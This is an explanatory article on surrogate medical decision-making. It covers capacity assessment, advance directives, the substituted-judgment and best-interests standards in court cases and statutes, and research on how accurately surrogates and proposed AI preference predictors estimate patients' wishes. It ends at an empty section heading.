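# Surrogate decision-making and patient preference predictors in medical ethics

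## When patients cannot decide: capacity, advance directives and surrogates

In surrogate decision-making, one person makes medical decisions for another who cannot make them. This is routine in hospitals, especially in intensive care and near the end of life. The surrogate is usually a relative, and much of law and ethics holds that the surrogate should aim to make the decision the patient would have made. Over the past two decades, ethicists have also proposed patient preference predictors, statistical or AI models that estimate what an individual patient would choose. The debate about these models bears on the wider question of when a prediction of someone's choice may replace the choice itself.

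*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. Ms. P is in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She has been on a ventilator for almost a week, her kidneys are beginning to fail, and low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have damaged her brain. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis. If she does not recover, they may also have to decide about a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe that allows ventilation for weeks or months. They take in what medical information they can and try to recall any conversation from which they could tell what their mother would want.

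### What capacity is

The decision falls to the children because Ms. P lacks capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to say which daughter should speak for her but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery, and a patient who is delirious on Monday may be lucid by Thursday.

*Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a review of psychiatric, ethical and legal writing, reports broad agreement that capacity rests on four abilities. Understanding means grasping the relevant information, such as what a tracheostomy is and what will probably happen without one. Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. A patient who can recite the dangers of gangrene but insists that her own blackened foot is healthy understands the facts but does not appreciate them. Reasoning means comparing the options and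 their consequences. The fourth ability is expressing a choice, by speech or any other means. The review also finds some consistency across legal systems in requiring a higher level of capacity when an intervention is graver or its effects last longer, so a patient might be judged able to decide about a blood test but not about an amputation.

Statutes define capacity a little differently. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which governs England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, as *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research* summarises it. For a person to lack capacity, the inability must also come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Unlike the previous list of abilities, the Act's list includes retaining information but does not include appreciation separately.

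*Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that findings of incapacity depend heavily on the exact standard used. The most common structured instrument, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, scores the four abilities separately but has no established cut-off, so researchers choose their own. In one sample of 215 Irish inpatients, a very demanding cut-off classed under 2% as wholly incapable of consenting to treatment. When the researchers applied the Irish legal criteria to the same sample, the figure was 34.9%. Agreement between assessors ranged from good to almost perfect in the ten studies that checked it, so careless assessment does not explain a gap that large. Assessors using the same standard mostly reach the same verdict, although borderline and fluctuating cases are harder. The large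 differences come from the choice of standard and from which decision the patient is being assessed on.

The review also supports the two qualifications in the definition. In one study, 24.3% of psychiatric patients lacked capacity at admission and only 5.4% at follow-up. In another, more patients failed to express a choice between two medicines or no treatment when they received more information, which suggests that how a doctor explains a decision can affect whether the patient can make it. If a doctor can safely postpone a decision, the patient may therefore soon be able to make it herself, but Ms. P's decision cannot wait long because of her kidneys.

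### How often patients lack capacity

The most cited pooled figures come from *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015), which combined 58 studies. The weighted average share of patients who lacked capacity to consent to treatment or admission was 34% in medical settings (95% confidence interval 25 to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric settings (39 to 51%), a difference that was not statistically significant. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) puts the share at roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults facing key medical decisions.

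In their newer review, Marcó-García and colleagues conclude that more than half of psychiatric inpatients can decide about their treatment or admission. But rates of incapacity ranged from 10% to 87% in studies that did not specify the treatment, so any single average may be misleading. Legal status accounts for part of this variation. About 76% of involuntary patients scored low on capacity to decide about their current treatment, compared with 30% of voluntary patients.

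Hospital staff find fewer patients without capacity than research studies do, because staff test only the patients they have doubts about, while studies test everyone in a sample. Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, followed 892 patients with an average age of 83 on a British acute ward. Staff formally assessed 140 of them (16%), nearly a third of those more than once, and found capacity lacking in 61% of the assessments. The rate was 82% for patients with delirium, 75% for those with dementia but no delirium, and 12% for those with no diagnosed disorder of brain or mind. Staff probably miss many cases. According to figures cited in *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2026 paper on training junior doctors, 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, and clinicians recognised this in only 42% of those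 affected. Some patients who sign consent forms therefore lack the capacity to consent, and nobody has looked for a surrogate for them.

### Advance directives and what planning has achieved

While they still have capacity, patients can make an advance directive, a statement that sets out their treatment wishes or names a surrogate. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a paper on switching off heart pumps, distinguishes three general forms in the United States. A living will gives instructions, for instance to refuse life support in a terminal illness. A health care power of attorney names the person who will decide. A combined form does both. State laws vary, but all 50 states treat the directive as an extension of the patient as she was when fully autonomous.

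Most people never write an advance directive. In a 2017 article cited by Funer and Hempeler, Yadav and colleagues estimated that about one in three American adults had a directive of any kind. Existing directives are often too vague to guide a decision, or concern a different situation from the one that has arisen. A living will that declines "heroic measures" if there is no hope of recovery would give Ms. P's children little help, because her doctors cannot yet say whether there is hope. *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, a 2023 study, notes that most American hospitals have by default given life-prolonging treatment unless a document says otherwise.

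For some thirty years the standard remedy has been advance care planning, in which people discuss their values and wishes with clinicians and family, choose a surrogate and write down the results. Public campaigns promoted it, and American insurers began paying for the conversations. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argued that it had failed. They cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews, covering some 1,600 articles, which found no evidence that planning influenced decisions at the end of life or made care more likely to fit the patient's goals. A later review of 62 high-quality articles also found no link between planning and quality of life or care that fit patients' goals. They also cited five randomised trials with just over 15,000 participants in total, who were nursing home residents, older adults in primary care, or people with cancer,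 heart failure or other serious illness. None found a meaningful difference from usual care in quality of life, use of health services or the fit between care and goals.

Their explanation is that planning works only if a long chain holds. They count eight links:

- The patient can state her goals and say which treatments would serve them in imagined future conditions.
- A clinician can draw those wishes out.
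- Someone records them.
- When she loses capacity, the directive or surrogate is available and her wishes have not changed.
- The surrogate decides from those wishes.
- The clinicians at the time read the record and bring it into the conversation.
- They honour it.
- The health system supplies the care she wanted.

Even if each of the eight links in the chain held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all eight would hold in only about 43% of cases. The real links are surely not independent, and nobody has measured them all, but the arithmetic makes it less puzzling that a sensible conversation can have so little effect on the care a person later receives.

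The article by Morrison and colleagues is a two-page opinion piece, and other evidence is more favourable to advance care planning. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* cites a review of 113 mostly American studies in which planning tended to be associated with less aggressive treatment, fewer hospital stays and more use of hospices. Much of the favourable evidence is observational, though, and people who choose to plan may already have been more inclined to avoid hospital. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of heart failure and found that planning increased both patients' willingness to choose hospice care and their use of it. Greater use of hospices benefits only the patients who wanted it, however.

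In the largest recent trial, however, an advance care planning programme increased potentially burdensome care at the end of life, which it was meant to reduce, among a subgroup of patients who died (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024, *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care*). The trial randomised 51 primary care practices with 64,915 older patients. The programme also increased the number of patients with newly recorded wishes. Only 4.6% of patients in the practices that offered it had a planning conversation with a facilitator, so the trial is a better test of rolling out such a programme than of the conversation itself.

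On balance, the evidence suggests that programmes promoting planning produce more documents but have not reliably changed the care people receive. A clear directive may still help a patient whose situation it fits. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed and want better planning tools. Morrison and colleagues would instead put the effort into having people name a trusted surrogate early and into improving conversations between that surrogate and the doctors when a real decision arises.

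### Surrogates and the order of guidance

A patient may name her own surrogate. If she has not, the law in many American states assigns the role to her next of kin, and a court may appoint a guardian for a person it has declared incompetent. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, a 2026 article on prison medicine, cites a study in which nearly half of hospitalised patients aged 60 or over needed a surrogate. Surrogates' decisions are not limited to life support. *Health Care System Distrust, Race, and Surrogate Decision-Making Regarding Code Status*, which recruited surrogates in three hospitals, counted decisions about life-sustaining treatment, procedures that need informed consent, and where the patient should be placed.

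The formal rules do not always determine who decides. According to the article on prison medicine, a study at one academic medical centre found that correctional officials took part in medical decisions for about half of the incarcerated patients studied, and that an official was the main surrogate in about a third of those cases. Such an official may know nothing about the patient's values and works for an employer with its own interests.

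Whoever decides needs something to decide by. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order, in which each source of guidance applies only when the one above it gives out:

1. The patient's present choice: a patient who has capacity decides for herself.
2. A valid advance directive: the surrogate and the doctors follow the instructions that the patient gave, while she had capacity, for a situation like this one.
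3. Substituted judgment: the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen with capacity, working from her values, past decisions and remarks.
4. Best interests: where nobody knows enough about her values, or she never had capacity, the decision-maker chooses what is best for her.

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking a directive above an inference about the patient's wishes. A directive is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient actually formed. It is also an act by the patient, a point they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that a directive does more than report a preference, much as signing a will disposes of property.

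The order varies by country. In England and Wales, a valid advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors if it applies to the situation at hand. Without one, decisions for a patient who lacks capacity are subject to a best-interests test, one of the legal standards Ahmed and Forbes (2026) used to audit a psychiatric ward in Devon. That test includes the patient's other past wishes, and substituted judgment is not a separate standard above it. Marcó-García and colleagues describe how Spanish courts now arrange support instead of declaring people incapacitated, so that a designated person helps the patient decide without overriding her will. Japan has no clear statute on medical surrogates, and *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* reports that family members and others who accompany the patient take part in the decision in practice.

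Since most patients leave no directive that fits, decisions usually rest on substituted judgment or best interests, and medical knowledge alone often cannot settle them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, observe that if one treatment were clearly best clinically, doctors could simply give it. (Even then some patients would refuse, as Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood.) In many cases no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a worse one, or a small chance of recovery against a long period of dependence. Whether to give Ms. P a tracheostomy is such a decision. Her doctors can estimate how likely she is to leave the hospital and in what condition. Her children have to work out, from what they know of her, how much that chance would be worth to her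 and how she would regard spending months on a ventilator to get it.

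## What the substituted-judgment standard asks a surrogate to do

Ms. P's children are trying to meet the substituted-judgment standard. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide the standard into a counterfactual question and a normative claim. The question is what this patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity to decide. The claim is that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. The usual justification for this claim is respect for the patient as someone who used to run her own life.

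Suppose Ms. P's doctors give her a one in five chance of going home, after months on a ventilator and with dialysis for the rest of her life. Her son remembers that she nursed her husband through a long decline and said afterwards that she would never put her family through that. Her daughter thinks the remark came from grief, and remembers how readily their mother accepted hard treatment for an earlier cancer. They disagree about the counterfactual question, and a letter or an old friend's recollection might settle it. If they come to agree that she would refuse, the daughter may still say that refusing would be a mistake and that they should not let their mother die of it. She is then rejecting the normative claim, and more evidence about their mother's character would not resolve that disagreement. Defenders of the standard would reply that doctors would have to respect Ms. P's refusal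 if she could make it herself, however unwise they thought it, and that she should not lose this protection because she is too ill to decide.

Some patients make their wishes so clear that the surrogate hardly has to imagine what they would want. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) describes Mr H, who had lived for seven years with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used in breathing. He had often said that he did not want a ventilator, and he repeated this when he began to struggle for breath. Once he was delirious, his wife told the doctor of his refusal. Braun and colleagues argue that she was reporting his decision rather than making one herself, and that surrogates in her position feel much less burdened. They contrast this case with that of Mrs F, who had advanced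 lung cancer and, after ten days on a ventilator, had also had a heart attack, a small stroke and kidney failure. She had never talked to her husband about medical care, and he asked the doctors to do everything. Substituted judgment is hardest in cases between these two, where the family knows the patient well but she never made clear what she would want in the situation they face.

### What American courts required as evidence

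Four American court decisions did the most to shape the standard. The last, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), reviews the other three.

Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness, after her brain had gone without oxygen. Her father asked for authority to have her respirator disconnected. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court had no doubt that she could choose to stop the machine if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understood the condition to which she would return. Friends had testified to things she had said, but the judges thought this testimony too weak to show what she would choose. They still allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" on whether she would refuse the respirator, because otherwise she would lose her right to refuse along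 with her capacity to decide. They also believed that the overwhelming majority of people would refuse it in her circumstances. The court therefore required very little evidence about Karen in particular, and based some of its confidence on a guess about what most people want.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court tried to work out what a patient would have decided when he could supply no evidence of it. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had an IQ of 10 and a mental age of about three, and lived in a state institution. He had leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50% chance of a remission lasting between two and thirteen months or somewhat longer, but had unpleasant side effects. A probate judge decided that he would be better off without it. The Supreme Judicial Court affirmed the decision in July 1976 and gave its reasons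 more than a year later. Saikewicz died that September. The judges reasoned that people without capacity have the same rights as everyone else, because they have the same human dignity, and that a court must therefore work out what the patient himself would have decided. Most people with his disease would accept chemotherapy, but the judges did not assume that he would. They considered how he would experience the treatment, given that he could not understand why strangers were hurting him.

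In *Matter of Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey court returned to the subject and set out what counts as evidence. Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing home resident whose nephew, her guardian, wanted her feeding tube removed; she died while the case was under way. The court held that the question was what this particular patient would have done, whatever a reasonable or average person might choose. A surrogate could rely on a living will, a spoken instruction, the patient's reactions to other people's treatment, her religious beliefs, or a consistent pattern in her own medical decisions. The weight of such evidence depended on how recent, consistent, thoughtful and specific it was, and on how mature the patient had been. An offhand remark by a healthy young person would not be clear proof twenty years later. The judges also admitted that they had been wrong to disregard what Karen Quinlan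 said to her friends. They then laid down three tests, any one of which would allow a surrogate to refuse life-sustaining treatment:

- **Subjective:** it is clear that this patient would have refused.
- **Limited-objective:** there is some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the pain of her continued life markedly outweighs any pleasure or satisfaction she still gets from it.
- **Pure-objective:** there need be no evidence of her wishes, but the burdens of her life must clearly outweigh its benefits, and her pain must be so severe and unavoidable that treating her would be inhumane. A past wish to be kept alive despite pain rules this test out.

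A surrogate with less evidence of the patient's wishes must show more suffering. If he can satisfy none of the tests, treatment continues. Only the subjective test applies substituted judgment in the full sense, and the court called it "naive to pretend" that a surrogate without adequate proof of the patient's wishes was exercising the patient's right to self-determination. The court limited these rules to nursing home residents like Conroy, with about a year or less to live. Two years later, it let the family of a 31-year-old woman in a vegetative state make a substituted judgment for her, although the evidence of her wishes was not clear and convincing.

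Missouri was much stricter. Nancy Cruzan's brain had gone without oxygen for 12 to 14 minutes after an accident, and doctors thought she might live another thirty years in a vegetative state. Her parents wanted to stop the tube feeding. Their main evidence was a "somewhat serious" conversation in which Cruzan, then 25, told a housemate that if sick or injured she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial judge thought this was enough. The state's supreme court called it unreliable and demanded either a formal living will or clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set this requirement and to defer only to the patient's own proven wishes, rather than leave the decision to her family. According to EBSCO's reference article *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, the Missouri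 courts eventually accepted new evidence and granted the parents' request.

Quinlan and Cruzan had both made the kind of casual remarks that young people make to friends. Courts treated such remarks differently depending on the state and the year. A strict standard of evidence protects patients against a mistaken death, but it also often keeps alive some who would have refused treatment, because most people never say anything formal enough to satisfy it. In 1988, New York's highest court went further and rejected substituted judgment altogether, reasoning that nobody should decide what quality of life is acceptable for someone else. It would act only on what the patient had expressed. A year later, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the best-interests standard for nearly the same reason and adopted substituted judgment.

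### Patients who never had capacity

Critics widely regard the *Saikewicz* reasoning as incoherent, and the two-part analysis shows where it fails. To answer the counterfactual question about Karen Quinlan, a surrogate takes the values she had before her injury and imagines her lucid again. Saikewicz had no earlier values of this kind. To imagine him with capacity, a surrogate has to give him a language, a history and some attitude to death and pain. A surrogate could invent many such men, some of whom would take the chemotherapy and others refuse it, and nothing about the real Saikewicz would make any of them a truer version of him.

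The Massachusetts court tried to stay close to the real man by having the imagined, competent Saikewicz take his actual incapacity into account. But a competent person asking what should happen to someone who cannot understand his treatment is asking what would be best for that patient. This is a best-interests judgment in different words, though its answer may well be right. The probate judge had decided by asking whether Saikewicz would be better off.

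In 1981, New York's highest court considered a similar patient, a 52-year-old man with bladder cancer who had been profoundly disabled for most of his life. The court called it "unrealistic" to ask what he would want if he were competent. It ordered his blood transfusions to continue because they did not cause excessive pain and he would deteriorate without them. The outcome was the opposite of that in Saikewicz's case, but concern for the patient's welfare could explain both, because chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz suffer a good deal for a few months of life.

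The Massachusetts judges had a defensible aim, which was to give a disabled man the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. They also had reason to fear what might happen if other people were free to judge whether his life was worth prolonging. The *Conroy* judges shared that fear, but they responded by limiting best interests to the patient's own pain and enjoyment and refusing to consider social usefulness. This protects the patient without inventing a choice for him. Yet the Massachusetts rule has remained influential. *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, guidance on children in state care, restates it as a duty to determine what the person would decide if he were competent.

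Young children, like Saikewicz, have never had capacity, but unlike him, most of them will gain it. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a case based on that of Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad to have changed her mind. If her doctors could have predicted this, they would have had some reason to oppose her refusal. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that such a prediction belongs in an assessment of the child's best interests and cannot support a substituted judgment of the kind made for adults, because the adult whose preferences it describes does not exist yet.

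### What the imagined patient knows and wants

Even for a patient who once had capacity, asking what she would choose if she were competent leaves open what else about her situation should change. Ms. P lacks capacity because illness has damaged her brain. If her children imagine her simply restored, they also remove one of the main reasons she might have for refusing treatment, because with a sound mind she could expect better months ahead. They have to imagine her with capacity only for the length of the decision and with her prognosis unchanged, as in the lucid interval in *Quinlan*. The imagined patient knows that she is ill and will lose capacity again, and she chooses for the person she is about to become. She must also be well informed. *Conroy* requires the surrogate to have at least as much medical information as a competent patient would need for her own consent, including the prognosis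 with and without treatment and the pain and dependence each would bring.

It is less clear which moment the patient's values should come from. Most accounts take them from when she last had capacity. But people often mispredict how they will feel in a condition they have never been in, as the ethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby pointed out on the podcast GeriPal (2024). A woman who has always said that she could not bear dialysis may find after three months that she can, so the surrogate's answer may depend on whether he imagines her deciding before or after she has got used to it. Another guest, the philosopher David Wendler, said that one could debate for hours whether a patient's prospective or retrospective preferences should take priority. He added that the facts would be hard to study, since only patients who had survived and recovered could say whether their surrogate had chosen well.

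Personal predictors are proposed models of a single patient's preferences. In a 2024 commentary on them, the philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would in fact make or at the choice most consistent with her values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues, who had proposed such a predictor, reply that it should aim at the choice that fits her values. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles prevented him from consenting to intravenous medicine when he had capacity. If he wants to live and would have refused the medicine only because of the phobia, they think it would be perverse to withhold it now on the ground that he would have refused. They say the same of choices that come from weakness of will or a passing emotional state.

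The example is persuasive but easy. The needle will not frighten an unconscious man, so the reason for his refusal has gone, and he would probably have been glad to be rid of the phobia. Ms. P's dread of being a burden on her children is harder to classify. It may be a fear she would disown on reflection, or it may be central to who she is. A surrogate who may correct for irrational motives has to decide which motives are irrational, and is likely to find fault with the ones that lead to a choice she dislikes. Aiming for the choice that fits the patient's values also weakens the defence of the normative claim, which was that patients with capacity can refuse treatment for bad reasons and that losing capacity should not take this protection away. Under this aim the patient loses some of that protection, and the defence has to rest on her values rather than her right to make up her own mind.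 In most cases, as Earp and colleagues say, the choice that fits the patient's values is also the one she would have made. But tests of surrogates and predictors normally compare a prediction with the option the patient picked, so they measure success at the target that Earp and colleagues reject.

Dan Brudney, also a philosopher, goes further and drops the question of what the patient would choose. On GeriPal, Blumenthal-Barby described his view as a third approach between substituted judgment and best interests. On this view, families really try to work out what sort of person the patient was and act in keeping with that. Their aim is authenticity, the part of autonomy that consists in a person's life following their own deep values, whoever makes the decision. Brudney's example is a fiercely independent man who always wanted to be out riding his Harley. The man's family ask which course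 fits a life like his, and need not ask what he would say about a ventilator, which he may never have thought about.

This seems closer to how families talk, and it does not assume there is always a definite answer to what the patient would have chosen. But it does not always give an answer either. The rider's independence might be a reason to avoid months of lying helpless, or a reason to endure them for any chance of riding again, and people who knew him could sincerely disagree about which was more like him.

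### Best interests and the mixed standards

When the patient's values are unknown or give no answer, surrogates fall back on her best interests. Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989) gave this two-standard model its usual form. Braun and colleagues summarise the best-interests standard as covering the patient's other interests as well as her health, with no presumption that she would want to be kept alive or that life support always serves her. The two objective tests in *Conroy* are narrower best-interests tests. They depend on weighing the patient's pain against her enjoyment, and they favour preserving life in doubtful cases. The judges deliberately declined to adopt a US presidential commission's broader definition, which included restored functioning and the quality of the life sustained.

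Wendler would move between the standards according to how strong and how certain the patient's view is. If a patient was committed all his life to refusing blood, respect for him outweighs any assessment of his interests. If the surrogate is unsure, best interests should take over. Wendler acknowledges that in the cases families and doctors agonise over, four experienced intensive care doctors might all disagree. The best-interests standard is therefore least useful in the cases where surrogates most need it. Patients also may not want a strict order of standards. One of the podcast's hosts recalled research in which most people wanted their surrogates to combine what they would have chosen with what seemed best for them, and only some wanted one standard alone.

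The English best-interests test includes elements of substituted judgment. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she had capacity, and anything else she would be likely to consider. The Act does not say how much weight each should have. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to see matters from the patient's point of view, but that her wishes need not prevail. An English judge who concludes that Ms. P would refuse dialysis must still ask whether withholding it is best for her, although a strongly held view will usually go a long way towards settling that question.

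German law is closer to the American standard. If no advance directive fits the situation, section 1827 of the Civil Code requires the legal representative to determine the patient's treatment wishes or presumed will and decide accordingly. The presumed will must be based on concrete indications, such as the patient's earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values. On its face, this leaves less room than *Quinlan* did to appeal to what most people would choose.

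In a 1988 case about a man in a vegetative state, the California Court of Appeal defended letting others decide for incapacitated patients. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the judges called the idea that a patient's right to choose survives incapacity "a legal fiction at best". They still thought that society shows more respect for a person by letting someone make a decision that reflects his interests than by doing whatever is technically possible. This reasoning gives surrogates good grounds to consult the patient's values, but it does not explain why those values should take priority when they conflict with something else that matters to him.

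### Former values against present contentment

Dementia produces that conflict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited and written about. She repeatedly painted the same picture, read mystery novels from random pages, and seemed to the student one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, while she had full capacity, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

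Dworkin thinks they should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, in pleasure and the absence of pain, from critical interests, in having a life that is good by one's own standards. Many people care how their lives end because they care about their lives as a whole, and he thinks Margo still has that interest even though she can no longer think about it. He also holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier decision.

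The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much about the shape of their lives as he supposes, since many take things as they come. People who write directives about dementia often know little about what living with it is like, and they cannot reconsider once they are demented. The woman with pneumonia may also have so little psychological connection to the woman who signed the directive that it is unclear why it should bind her. Dresser thinks doctors should protect the woman as she is now, enjoying her life.

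A defender of Dworkin can reply that these doubts would also count against refusals by patients with capacity, which doctors respect even though those patients don't know how they would feel afterwards. And if Margo were no longer the woman who signed, her children would be visiting a stranger, which nobody believes. Dresser's best answer is that a man who refuses dialysis with capacity gives up his life for values he still holds, while Margo would lose hers for values she has forgotten. *Conroy* quotes a comparison between a patient's past wishes and a will, which the law respects although the testator never sees his gifts arrive. But a dead testator, unlike Margo, has no pleasures left to lose. As far as anyone could tell, neither did Karen Quinlan or Nancy Cruzan, so their cases give little guidance about Margo.

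In the two-part analysis, Margo's directive answers the counterfactual question less conclusively than it appears to, so the normative claim may not be the only part in dispute. If Margo were lucid for an interval and could see how content she was, she might stand by her refusal, or she might say that she had been picturing something much worse. Earp and colleagues allow that the present attitudes of a patient without capacity may deserve consideration in their own right, and the English Act requires decision-makers to consider both past and present wishes, but neither source specifies which should prevail.

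Dworkin's argument is strongest when the patient has left a clear directive, written when she understood the disease and foresaw that she might be happy while living with it. Few patients leave one. Dresser's argument is stronger when a surrogate has to infer, from only remarks and habits, that a contented woman would have refused antibiotics, because the inference may be mistaken and her enjoyment is plain to see.

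## How accurately surrogates predict patients' choices

Ms. P's son and daughter disagree about what their mother would choose, so at least one of them is wrong, but nobody can check because she is too ill to answer. Researchers therefore study people who still have capacity. They ask a patient what she would want if she fell ill in a certain way, ask her surrogate to predict her answer, and count how often the two match. On average, surrogates are right about two times in three. Whether that is good depends on how easy the answers were to guess and how reliably the patient's own answer reflects what she would want.

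### The standard experiment

Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, used a short version of the test with 426 dialysis patients and the surrogates they had named. Patients and surrogates separately considered two hypothetical situations. In one, the patient "develops a severe complication and cannot speak for themself", and the medical team thinks recovery is unlikely and dialysis will no longer help. In the other, the patient has advanced dementia. Each person could choose care aimed at delaying death, choose care aimed at comfort without life-sustaining treatment, or say they were not sure. At the start of the trial, about four in ten pairs gave matching answers in both situations.

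Most questionnaires are longer, covering several illnesses and asking about resuscitation, ventilation, tube feeding and other treatments one at a time. The surrogate answers as if deciding for the patient, and accuracy is the share of individual answers that match the patient's. Song and colleagues' test was harder because a pair had to match on both questions. If a pair had a 64% chance of matching on each question, and the two matches were independent, it would match on both only 41% of the time. Their result of four in ten is therefore roughly consistent with the usual two in three for single questions. Accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers, since a surrogate choosing between yes and no will be right by luck more often than one choosing among five options.

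Researchers also have to decide how to count people who are unsure. Song and colleagues counted a pair as disagreeing even if both said they were not sure. Other researchers have counted such answers differently, and the choice can change the result considerably. In a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, Moorman and colleagues found that surrogates made errors in 12 to 22% of cases and were uncertain in another 11 to 16%, which leaves 62 to 77% correct. Counting only the surrogates who gave an answer would raise that to roughly 74 to 87%.

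### The 2006 review

The figure of two in three comes mainly from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63 to 72%).

Accuracy depended heavily on the patient's condition. Surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment after a stroke or with dementia. Doctors were less accurate than relatives. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were about as accurate (69%) as those whom the law would assign (68%). Morrison and colleagues, who want people to name a trusted surrogate early, therefore cannot argue that doing so leads to better predictions, though a patient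 may have other reasons to want a particular person to decide.

Where a study allowed the answer "uncertain", Shalowitz and colleagues counted it as accepting treatment. This fits hospital practice, since doctors usually treat unless somebody refuses. But it means that when a patient was uncertain and her surrogate chose treatment, they counted the surrogate's prediction as correct.

Wendler now thinks even 68% overstates surrogates' accuracy in the cases that matter. On GeriPal he pointed out that the studies include easy decisions, such as whether to stop a bleed in a 25-year-old who could expect decades of good health. For a hard decision, such as whether to intubate a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease, he put accuracy at close to 50%, or about chance. That is somewhat lower than the review's 58% for dementia and stroke. Ms. P's case is certainly closer to the hard ones, because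 her children have to predict how she would view a long, uncertain recovery with a damaged brain, a condition she has never been in.

Patients expect surrogates to be much more accurate than they are. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), an early study of chronically ill elderly people, 87% of patients thought their relatives would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctors would. Only 16% had discussed resuscitation with a relative, and 7% with a doctor.

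### Studies since 2006

Newer work has found similar average accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles published between 1994 and 2022, of which 26 examined how well surrogates knew the patient's preferences or values. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies that reported a percentage found accuracy between 64% and 75%. Some of these studies are older than the 2006 review, so the two figures are not fully independent. Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, still cite the older figure for the claim that surrogates are wrong in a third of cases. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, put the error at between a third and a half.

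The differences between studies are much larger than any change over time. In a British study led by Dening, which included 60 pairs, surrogates were right 39% of the time on average, and only 51% of the time even about the patient's current health. In a Canadian study led by Bravo, they were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and 36% about stroke, two conditions that the 2006 review had grouped together. The studies used different questionnaires, scoring rules and patients, so nobody can tell how much of this spread reflects real differences in what surrogates know.

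Chau's study in Hong Kong comes closer than most to the situation in which surrogates are needed, because it included people with cognitive impairment. Caregivers correctly predicted older people's answers about moving into residential care for 79.5% of those without impairment and 62.5% of those with it. Either the impaired people had become harder to predict or their answers had become less settled, and both would make a surrogate's job harder.

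It is less clear whether closeness to the patient helps. Wendler said on the podcast that there is good evidence that people predict worse the more intimate they are with the patient. Some of the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed suggest the opposite. In one, spouses predicted the patient's answers more accurately than adult children did, and surrogates from families with little conflict did better than others. In another, wives were right 74% of the time and husbands 69%. None of these differences is big enough to identify a type of relative who predicts reliably.

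### Surrogates' own preferences

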